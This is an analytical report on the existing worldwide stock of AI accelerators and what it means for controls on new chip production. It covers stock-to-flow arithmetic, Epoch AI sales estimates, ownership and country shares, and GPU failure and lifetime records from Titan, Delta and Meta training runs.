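# Existing stocks of AI accelerators and the limits of controls on new chip production

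## What controls on chip production count, and what they leave out

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Many plans for governing AI focus on controlling these chips because developers of the most capable models need thousands of them working together, and very few companies can make them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers have drafted international agreements that go further, under which inspectors would count chips at the factory or governments would halt production.

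A production-point control is any rule that counts, limits or blocks AI chips during manufacture or at first sale. It does not cover the millions of accelerators that companies have already bought. How much this matters depends on how many of these accelerators there are, how long they stay in use, and what the rule is for.

Inspectors counting new chips would have only a few places to watch. Designers such as Nvidia send their blueprints to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes the logic die, which does the arithmetic, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC joins memory and logic in one package, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware. Testing and assembly into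 servers follow. The notes to Article VI of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest monitoring every step from memory and die production onward, plus the lithography machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors could also estimate the most a plant can produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Huawei's chips come through a separate manufacturing chain, so a count at TSMC would miss them.

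### Stock and flow

The stock is all the working AI chips that exist on a given date. The flow is the new chips factories add over a period, usually a year.

Suppose the world holds 10 million identical chips on January 1. Over the year, factories deliver 5 million more and owners retire 1 million, which leaves a stock of 14 million on December 31. The flow is the 5 million chips delivered that year. Dividing the stock by the flow gives a stock-to-flow ratio of 2.8 years, which is how long factories would need to make the whole stock again at that pace.

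Suppose a control at the point of production begins the next morning, and its inspectors never miss a chip. If factories deliver another 5 million chips that year, the inspectors record all 5 million but none of the earlier 14 million. If the control is a complete ban, the inspectors have no new chips to record, and the 14 million stay in use except for those their owners retire.

### Three units for one stock

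Chips differ a great deal, so the size of a stock depends on the unit used to measure it. The number of chips is the easiest measure for an inspector to check, by reading identifiers off the hardware. Computing power is a better indicator of how large a model someone could train. Outsiders can sometimes observe electricity use through grid data or meters, and Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into a rough estimate of how many calculations it performs.

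The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, the researchers take each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divide it by that of one H100, and multiply by the number of chips. For a mixed stock with $n_i$ chips of type $i$, each with peak speed $p_i$:

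$$C = \sum_i n_i \,\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

The figures below are based on Epoch AI's quarterly sales table. The power column gives the chips' rated maximum draw. A whole data center draws roughly twice as much, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity.

| One million chips of type | Computing power (million H100e) | Chip power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| H20 (a cut-down version for China) | 0.15 | 0.4 |
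| H100 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

In a hypothetical stock of one million A100s from 2020 and one million B300s from 2025, the A100s would make up half of the chips but account for only 22 percent of the electricity use and 11 percent of the computing power. People could therefore look at the same inventory and disagree about whether old chips matter, depending on which measure they use.

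Converting between units requires assumptions about the mix of chips. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. If the same capacity held only A100s, and the facility needed twice the power of the chips themselves, it would amount to about 0.75 million H100e. Growth rates also depend on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the number of TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

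H100e is based on specification-sheet figures and leaves out some things that users care about. IFP, a US think tank, points out that the H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running finished models. Each chip still counts as one H100e. An Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips shows the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. The index gives newer chips more weight, and older chips less, than H100e does.

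Estimates of the stock also differ in which chips they include. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 forecasting project, counts only chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,000. This measure is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, and the H100 scores about 15,800. Based on the H100e figures above, an H20 would score around 2,400 and be excluded. Epoch AI includes the H20 and estimates that Nvidia shipped close to a million of them in 2024.

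### What a count starting today would miss

Most of the omitted chips are running, and these make up the installed base. Its size is uncertain even to people who follow sales closely, partly because the delay between delivery and operation isn't known precisely. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

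Some chips have been delivered to customers but not yet switched on. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Other chips stay in warehouses for longer because the grid cannot supply enough power. Stored chips draw no electricity, so outside observers cannot detect them from power use.

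Controls on chip production also miss transfers of existing chips. Factory records can identify the first buyer, but they don't capture a resale that moves the chip to a new owner and perhaps a new country. Renting also changes who can use the computing power. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The deal gave Anthropic a large amount of additional compute without requiring any new chips.

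Smuggled chips make up another part of the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China in breach of US export rules through the end of 2025. These categories overlap, since a smuggled chip may be in use and a stored chip may be for sale.

Old sales records give some information about existing chips, since manufacturers know roughly what they shipped. But a shipment record from 2023 does not show where a chip is now or whether it still works, and Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for retired chips.

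### What "bounding total compute" can mean

Advocates of chip controls often speak of limiting the world's total computing power, which can mean at least three things.

One goal is to know the total number of chips within a stated margin, such as a hypothetical range of 13 to 15 million worldwide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an early scheme of this sort, called "AI chip accounting". States would report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge chips to an international organization, and keep the list current. Inspectors would then check that "not many" such chips were in use at undeclared locations. The hard part is dealing with chips that no declaration, record or inspection has accounted for. Even perfect factory inspection would only stop new chips from adding to their number, because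 it doesn't cover chips that have already been made.

Another is to stop the stock from growing, which happens once factories deliver no more chips than owners retire. In the example, that means a cap of 1 million chips a year. A ban on production stops growth immediately, and nobody needs to know how large the stock is. The draft If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty reserves such a ban for the case where monitoring production and preventing smuggling turn out to be infeasible. Even under a ban, the amount of compute in operation could keep rising for a while as owners installed chips they had already received. On Epoch AI's figures, if a ban had begun at the end of 2025, installing those chips would have raised operating compute to 20 million H100e, an increase of a quarter (from 16 million) or two thirds (from 12 million).

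The most demanding aim is to reduce the total stock of chips below a target. Factory controls can't remove existing chips, so meeting the target depends on chips failing, being retired or being confiscated.

A government can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. For example, it could keep an accurate register of chips while the stock triples every year, or stop the stock from growing without knowing how large it is. Some proposed limits fit none of the three aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding concentrations of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, which would restrict where compute can be located but not the world total.

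### The blind-spot argument and the reply to it

The case that production-point controls have a serious blind spot rests on four premises:

1. The existing stock is large compared with annual production.
2. It lasts.
3. Nobody can count it from the factory.
4. It is enough, on its own, for the activity that the control is meant to limit.

If all four hold, a control on new chips leaves that activity possible for years. Different researchers have made parts of this argument, mostly in passing. An early statement comes from Wasil and colleagues, writing about tracking and reporting mechanisms inside chips. They note that advanced chips without such mechanisms are "already in circulation" and that a verification regime may have to retrofit this "legacy hardware" or phase it out. They also list the use of older chips as a way to evade customs monitoring, but they do not estimate how many such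 chips there are. On durability, Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Counting chips as they leave the factory misses older chips almost by definition, and designers of verification schemes plan for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating chips at a starting date and then monitoring them. Monitoring fabrication plants can locate chips not yet made, but the paper relies on self-reporting and physical inspection for the rest. The 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues also treats locating existing chips and tracking new ones as separate tasks.

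Whether the old stock is enough depends heavily on the activity. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. An H100 can perform about $2\times10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. At 50 percent utilization, which is what the same researchers assume when they estimate training costs, a run of that size needs

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.5 \times 2\times10^{15}} = 10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 11{,}600\ \text{chip-days}.$$

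Sixteen H100s would finish in two years, and a thousand would finish in about twelve days. A thousand is one 20,000th of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Utilization may well be lower in practice, but no plausible correction would offset a factor of 20,000.

The premise looks weaker if the aim is to stop the leading companies from scaling up as fast as they have been. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. It and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With no new chips, the two could quadruple their compute once by taking over most of everyone else's, but a second quadrupling would take more than the world has. They could still train new models on the compute they had, as Epoch AI notes of any future slowdown in compute growth.

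The reply to the blind-spot argument is that old chips soon stop mattering. The first of its two versions is that chips have short lifetimes. The notes to Article VI of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty describe the life cycle of AI chips as "typically only a few years". The notes use this to explain why the treaty would treat sales of chips more leniently than sales of chipmaking equipment, which can produce new chips for many years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that chips last three to six years.

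The other version relies on growth, and it would work even if chips lasted forever. If the stock multiplies by $g$ each year and no chips are retired, chips more than $n$ years old make up a fraction $g^{-n}$ of it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up one ninth of the total. If the stock instead multiplied by 2.5 each year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds quarterly additions have grown since 2024, they would make up about a sixth. This is why Epoch AI begins its Nvidia data in 2022 and calls the effect of depreciation on its totals negligible.

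Epoch AI wrote that to justify a sales dataset, in a context where production keeps rising. A control that only counts new chips might let production keep growing, and the share of the stock that inspectors had never seen would then shrink quickly. The number of unseen chips would not shrink with it, which matters if a thousand of them are enough. A ban would stop the growth, so the old chips would become less important only as they failed or their owners switched them off.

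## How large the stock is: evidence from sales records

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so outsiders have to infer the number from revenue, prices, satellite images and executives' remarks to investors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI does this for the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI calls the resulting database the most complete public picture of the world's AI compute (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

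### From revenue to chips

Nvidia discloses the most, reporting its "compute" revenue each quarter separately from its networking revenue. Compute revenue came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The researchers assume that 95 to 99 percent of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. They then divide the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell chips brought in "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the quarter ending April 2025. Finally, they divide each model's revenue by its average price, which they estimate from press reports and analysts.

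Suppose Nvidia reports $30 billion of compute revenue for a quarter, with 98 percent of it from hardware and 70 percent of the hardware revenue from Blackwell. That makes $20.6 billion of Blackwell sales. At $37,000 each, the average price that Epoch AI lists for the B200, this would buy about 560,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Reported prices for a B200 range from $30,000 to $40,000, which would put the number of chips between about 510,000 and 690,000.

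Google doesn't disclose its TPU purchases, but it buys TPUs through Broadcom, which reports revenue from AI semiconductors. That revenue was about $20 billion in Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year, of which roughly $13 billion came from custom accelerators. You and colleagues attribute about $12 billion of that to Google. To estimate the price per chip, they add up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then add Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000/(1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Most of their prices are close to outside estimates, except for the TPU v7, which they put at $12,000 and one research firm put at $8,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would correspond to one and a half times as many chips.

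AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as a single figure. AMD has said that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and the researchers use that statement to estimate the split for other periods.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon on two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. According to satellite data and company statements, these account for about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI judges that this is about half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon has deployed, and so estimates the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. It has less confidence in this estimate than in any of its others.

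Outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 production of the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip, range from about 300,000 to 653,000, and the researchers used 600,000. The US Commerce Department gave a lower total, 200,000, for all Ascend chips that year, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

Adding up the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales table through September 2025 gives these shares:

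| Designer | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 64% |
| Google | 28% | 17% |
| Amazon | 15% | 9% |
| AMD | 4% | 6% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% |

The best-documented company therefore supplies almost two thirds of the computing power but less than half of the chips. This makes the world's total computing power easier to estimate than the number of chips.

### How far off the total could be

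Epoch AI gives 90 percent confidence intervals for most of its estimates. The top of a typical interval is about twice the bottom, but the intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For the third quarter of 2024, the interval is 676,000 to 930,000 chips for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales, and 100,000 to 231,000 for Google's TPU v5p.

Nvidia's own figures provide a check on the largest part of the total. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, excluding sales to China, and the company put its Blackwell shipments at 3 million, both through October 2025. Epoch AI's table adds up to about 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The split between generations is somewhat off, but the sum is within 3 percent of Nvidia's. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI also used Huang's figures as evidence of the average Hopper price.

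If the Nvidia estimates are right and all the others are too high by a factor of 1.5, the world total through September 2025 falls from 16.5 million H100e to 14.6 million. If the others are all too low by the same factor, it rises to 19.5 million. The other estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, because the estimates for different companies are based on different evidence.

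Some chips are missing from the database because its figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the end of that year for Google, and in 2024 for the other three companies. Epoch AI doesn't correct for the late starts, reasoning that the other three made less than 10 percent of chips in early 2024. In its own table, however, they account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year, partly because the table spreads Amazon's annual total evenly over four quarters. Even if they had also supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in 2022 and 2023, the total through September 2025 would be only about 3 percent higher. Their share of the number of chips sold in early 2024 was larger, and if they had also had that share in 2022 and 2023, the total number of chips would be about 8 percent higher.

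The database also omits smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this omission to change the results meaningfully. Epoch AI leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

Sales records don't include finished chips that nobody has bought. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the start of 2026. Those chips would add 3.5 percent to a stock of 20 million H100e.

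The database doesn't deduct retired chips, which causes an error in the other direction. Removing every chip sold before October 2023 would cut the September 2025 total by only 6 percent in computing power and 12 percent in number of chips.

### Growth through 2026

The January 2026 table gives a total of 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million, nearly three times as high.

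Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period. When Epoch AI fitted one trend to all quarterly sales since 2022, it found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the boom after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. In its October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI separated the periods and found slower growth since 2024, at 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. The signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recognized no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

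Epoch AI updated the sales database on November 24, 2026. Its growth figures from that autumn allow two rough estimates of the stock at the end of September. According to one figure, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the 16.5 million H100e sold by September 2025 became about 43 million. The second estimate starts from the 11.6 million H100e that manufacturers added in the year to September 2025. If they added 2.5 times as much in the following year, or 29 million, the total reached about 45 million. Both estimates are extrapolations and carry over all the uncertainty in the 2025 figures. They suggest that more than half of the computing power in existence in autumn 2026 was less than a year old.

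### The stock-to-flow ratio

A simple formula links the growth of production to the size of the existing stock. Let $F$ be the computing power that factories added in the latest year. Suppose additions have grown by a factor $g$ every year for a long time and no chips retire. Factories then added $F/g$ the year before, $F/g^2$ the year before that, and so on. The stock $S$ is the sum:

$$S = F + \frac{F}{g} + \frac{F}{g^2} + \dots = F\,\frac{g}{g-1}$$

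Dividing by $F$ gives the stock-to-flow ratio:

$$\frac{S}{F} = \frac{g}{g-1}$$

The ratio of the existing stock to annual production is 1.5 years if additions triple each year, 1.67 years if they grow 2.5-fold, and 3 years if they grow 1.5-fold. The ratio is higher when growth is slower because earlier years account for more of the total.

Manufacturers added about 13 million H100e in 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million, so the ratio of total stock to annual additions was about 1.5 years. Additions in 2025 were about 2.5 times those in 2024, and the formula gives a ratio of 1.67 years for steady growth at that rate. The actual ratio was lower because growth had been much faster in 2023, which left fewer old chips than steady growth would have. Based on the extrapolations above, the ratio had risen to about 1.6 years by September 2026.

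This ratio is more reliable than the total. If all of Epoch AI's estimates were too high by the same proportion, correcting them would reduce both the stock and the flow but leave the ratio unchanged. An error that affects only old chips, such as ignoring retirements, does change the ratio, but even excluding every chip sold before October 2023 would lower the September 2025 figure only from 1.43 to 1.34.

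The ratio also depends on the unit. The next table again uses the January 2026 edition and compares the stock at the end of September 2025 with additions over the previous twelve months. Its power row counts only the chips' own power and omits Amazon's oldest chips, for which the sales table lists no power rating.

| Unit | Stock | Added in a year | Ratio (years) | Under 1 year old | 1 to 2 years | Over 2 years |
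|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 16.5 million H100e | 11.6 million H100e | 1.4 | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Rated power | 10.9 GW | 6.8 GW | 1.6 | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| Chips | 19.3 million | 10.2 million | 1.9 | 53% | 35% | 12% |

The rows differ because newer chips are more powerful. The average chip sold in the year to September 2025 had the computing power of 1.14 H100s, twice the average of the year before. Nvidia had moved from Hopper to Blackwell, which is about 2.5 times as fast, and Google had replaced the TPU v5e with the v6e, which is more than four times as fast. Computing power added per year therefore grew by a factor of 2.9, while the number of chips added grew by a factor of about 1.5. Growth in electricity use falls between the two, since newer chips draw more power but do more computing per watt.

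For an inspector who has to find individual devices, then, the existing stock equals about 1.9 years of production. If the number of chips made each year kept growing by a factor of only 1.5, that ratio would rise toward the 3 years that the formula gives.

### How old the chips are

By the same reasoning, chips less than a year old make up $F/S = (g-1)/g$ of the stock's computing power, which is 60 percent when additions grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. Chips one to two years old make up another 24 percent, and older chips make up the remaining 16 percent. If additions grew by a factor of only 1.5 each year, chips more than two years old would make up 44 percent.

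In September 2025, 70 percent of the stock's computing power was less than a year old, a larger share than the formula implies at 2.5-fold growth. The difference is partly due to the 2023 boom and partly due to the database's late start dates, since any missing chips from before 2022 would all fall in the oldest group.

The oldest 6 percent in the table still comes to about 1 million H100e, spread over 2.3 million chips. That is about a thousand times the computing power needed for a two-week training run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

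### Delivered chips and running chips

These totals count delivered chips. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if owners had switched on everything sold by the end of September, or 12 million if they had switched on only what was sold by the end of June.

The difference is large because sales are growing quickly. Manufacturers sold about a fifth of the entire stock in the last quarter of 2025, so a three-month delay left about a fifth of the world's AI compute not yet running.

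CoreWeave's installation times favor the shorter delay, but they are counted from when CoreWeave receives the hardware. Nvidia may record a sale earlier, for example when it sells chips to a company that assembles servers, and those servers then have to reach a data center.

A lack of electricity could also delay installation. Epoch AI estimates that running every chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand. This assumes that a data center draws 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, a ratio based on one recent type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI uses a ratio of two elsewhere, which would reduce the requirement to about 24 GW.

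### Who owns the stock and where it went

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, much of it in its own TPUs. Declarations from these five companies could therefore cover most of the computing power that a factory count would miss.

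The other 29 percent came to nearly 6 million H100e. Epoch AI has confident estimates for some of the smaller owners, such as Tesla, but no comprehensive breakdown of the rest, which is mostly Nvidia hardware. It assigns ownership based on company statements, financial filings and analysts' estimates, without strict legal criteria. The percentages can't serve as an inventory, but they are a good guide to where one should begin.

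The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute use in December 2025 at 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, particularly for labs inside larger companies, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The median estimates total 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 percent of running compute if the installation delay is one quarter and about half if it is two quarters. Inspectors could use a list of owners to find out whom to ask about the chips, but they would need rental contracts or usage records to learn which developer was training on them.

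The stock is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites researchers who used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. They put 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18 percent or so is in the rest of the world.

Customs records are least reliable when someone has a reason to hide a shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The Chinese share still agrees with a separate estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of its estimate of all Chinese AI compute. This implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100e,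 or 10 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide.

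## How long chips keep working: evidence from failure and replacement records

Counting failed chips in the totals makes little difference while most of the stock is new, but it matters more if production stops and the stock ages. A chip's physical lifetime is how long it works before it fails beyond repair. Its service lifetime, which is how long its owner wants to keep running it, may be shorter.

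Operators rarely publish how long their chips last. They instead publish error logs and accounts of interrupted training runs, which readers often mistake for counts of chips that have permanently failed.

### Errors, interruptions and replacements

An error is a fault that a chip or its software logs. An interruption happens when a job stops, and a replacement happens when an operator permanently removes a card. Most errors and most interruptions don't lead to a replacement.

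An A100 or H100 can return to service after a memory error that its error-correcting code can't fix. The GPU's software tries to end only the affected program and stops using that part of the memory. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the faulty memory row with one of 512 spares. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that these mechanisms handled 92 percent of such errors on H100s. One recovery took 19 hours, most of it spent clearing the server of jobs and resetting it.

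*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after faults, calls a failure "fatal" if the hardware needs a reset, repair or replacement. A chip can therefore still be usable after a "fatal" failure. The paper cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which restarting resolved 73 percent.

One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In a Meta training job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical faults to seven servers (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months.

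### Failure rates and age

Engineers describe aging with a hazard rate $h(t)$, the rate at which chips that have reached age $t$ fail. The share still working at that age is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

Many kinds of hardware have a high failure rate at first because of manufacturing and installation faults. The rate then falls to a steady level for some years and climbs again as parts wear out.

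Studies often report failures per GPU-year (one GPU in service for one year). Observing 1,000 GPUs for one year or 100 GPUs for ten years gives 1,000 GPU-years either way, but only the ten-year record contains information about old chips.

### Titan and Summit

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years.

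Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. They counted a GPU as failed if it had an uncorrectable memory error (3,093 GPUs) or lost its connection to the host processor (1,127). These failures often but not always led to a replacement. The other 15,099 GPUs, or 78 percent of the total, had neither failure on record.

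The full dataset covers more than 30,000 GPUs, so over 10,000 must have arrived from 2016 onward, more than twice the number of recorded failures among the older cards. The operators probably removed thousands of cards that had not failed by this definition. Nobody knows how long those would have lasted, so we can't conclude that 78 percent would have lasted seven years.

The 4,220 failures over 100,000 GPU-years work out to about 4 per 100 GPUs a year. The rate for the older cards alone was higher, because the total includes time on newer cards, few of which failed.

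Lost connections were most common when the GPUs were about 3.5 years old, and memory errors peaked near that age and again later. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, attributes the failures that began in 2016 to silver sulfide corroding a resistor on the circuit boards. GPUs farther from the cool air failed more often. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, also found lower survival in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one.

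Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, used V100 GPUs. Cui and colleagues cite published work on memory errors in Summit's GPUs, but these errors are little evidence of how long a chip lasts. An uncorrectable memory error on a V100 stopped the job and forced a reset, whereas newer GPUs can often keep running.

### Delta

Cui and colleagues tracked 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days on Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The logs contain more than 16,000 critical errors, although the most common type can come from faulty user programs. Over the same periods, the operators replaced four A100s that would not boot and two H100s with memory faults.

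The four A100 failures occurred over 1,098 GPU-years, a rate of 0.36 percent a year, and the two H100 failures over 243 GPU-years, or 0.82 percent a year. Six failures are too few to estimate these rates precisely. If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.93 percent for the A100s and 0.10 to 2.97 percent for the H100s, so these data can't show which model lasts longer. Pooling the two models gives a rate of 0.45 percent a year, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.97 percent.

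Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a large training cluster. Average utilization was 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s, and about three quarters of jobs used a single GPU. The operators found that one common A100 fault was highly correlated with heavy machine-learning benchmarks, so heavier use might also raise the replacement rate.

### Llama 3 and other training runs

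Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which Meta blamed 148 on GPUs and 72 on their memory. The annual rate is

$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 interruptions per 100 chips. If each one meant a permanently lost chip, and the rate stayed constant, half the fleet would be gone after $\ln 2/0.091 \approx 7.6$ years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the GPU share of Meta's interruptions as 30.1 percent, which would be 126 rather than 148 and would lower the annual rate to about 8.

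But Meta counted stopped jobs, not replaced chips. At Delta's pooled replacement rate, Meta would have replaced about 11 chips in those 54 days. The true number could well have been higher, since Meta's work was more demanding than Delta's, but the interruption count isn't enough to determine it.

Interruption rates also depend on how a company runs its cluster. Salpekar and colleagues describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU memory caused 155 of its 678 interruptions and GPU compute faults caused 50. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 3 memory or compute interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Compute faults, once the top cause, became rarer after engineers fixed specific problems and isolated faulty GPUs. But Salpekar and colleagues still expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 29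 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year from all causes. That is nearly three times the total rate in the 32,000-GPU job.

Smaller runs have had higher reported failure rates. The 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* cites one to two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM. It does not give the number of cards that needed replacing.

| Fleet | Chips | Time observed | Event | Events per 100 chips a year |
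|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, older cards | 19,319 | up to 7 years | memory error or lost connection | at least 4 |
| Delta A100s | 448 | 895 days | replacement | 0.4 |
| Delta H100s | 608 | 146 days | replacement | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | interruption from GPU or memory | 9 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | not stated | interruption from GPU or memory | about 3 |
| BLOOM | 384 | not stated | "GPU failure" | 14 to 27 |

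### Why these rates can't be projected over decades

Delta's records contain almost no information on whether a chip's hazard rate rises with age. Assuming it never rises, Delta's pooled rate implies that half of a fleet would still be working after 155 years, which is not a credible estimate.

A Weibull curve, a standard model of aging, gives the share of chips surviving to age $t$ as $S(t)=\exp(-(t/\lambda)^k)$, where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ determines how the hazard rate changes with age. Every curve in the next table fits Delta's result of 4 replacements among 448 A100s in 2.45 years.

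| $k$ | Hazard rate | Half the fleet has failed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 189 years |
| 2 | proportional to age | 22 years |
| 3 | proportional to age squared | 10 years |
| 5 | proportional to the fourth power of age | 6 years |

Four replacements are too few to tell these curves apart. The Llama 3 figure is even less useful, because a 54-day run can't show what happens to chips after several years. The figure could overstate permanent losses today and understate them for ten-year-old chips.

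The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. They also assume that cards fail independently, but a shared defect can affect thousands of cards at about the same time. An engineer estimating Titan's failure rate in 2015 would have had three years of data on more than 18,000 GPUs, all from before the resistor failures began.

### The claim of one to three years

Press coverage has also carried a much shorter estimate, that a GPU at 60 to 70 percent utilization typically lasts one to two years, and three at most. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, published by Tom's Hardware, attributes it to a social media post by an investor, Tech Fund, quoting someone described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet. Tom's Hardware could not verify the person's name, and the reported quote does not include a fleet size or a count of failures.

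BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeated the claim in 2026 that heavy use destroys an accelerator within three years. The same article cites Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as saying that the company still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at 100 percent utilization. His remark is hard to reconcile with the claim, although TPUs aren't GPUs and it doesn't show how many of the original chips survive.

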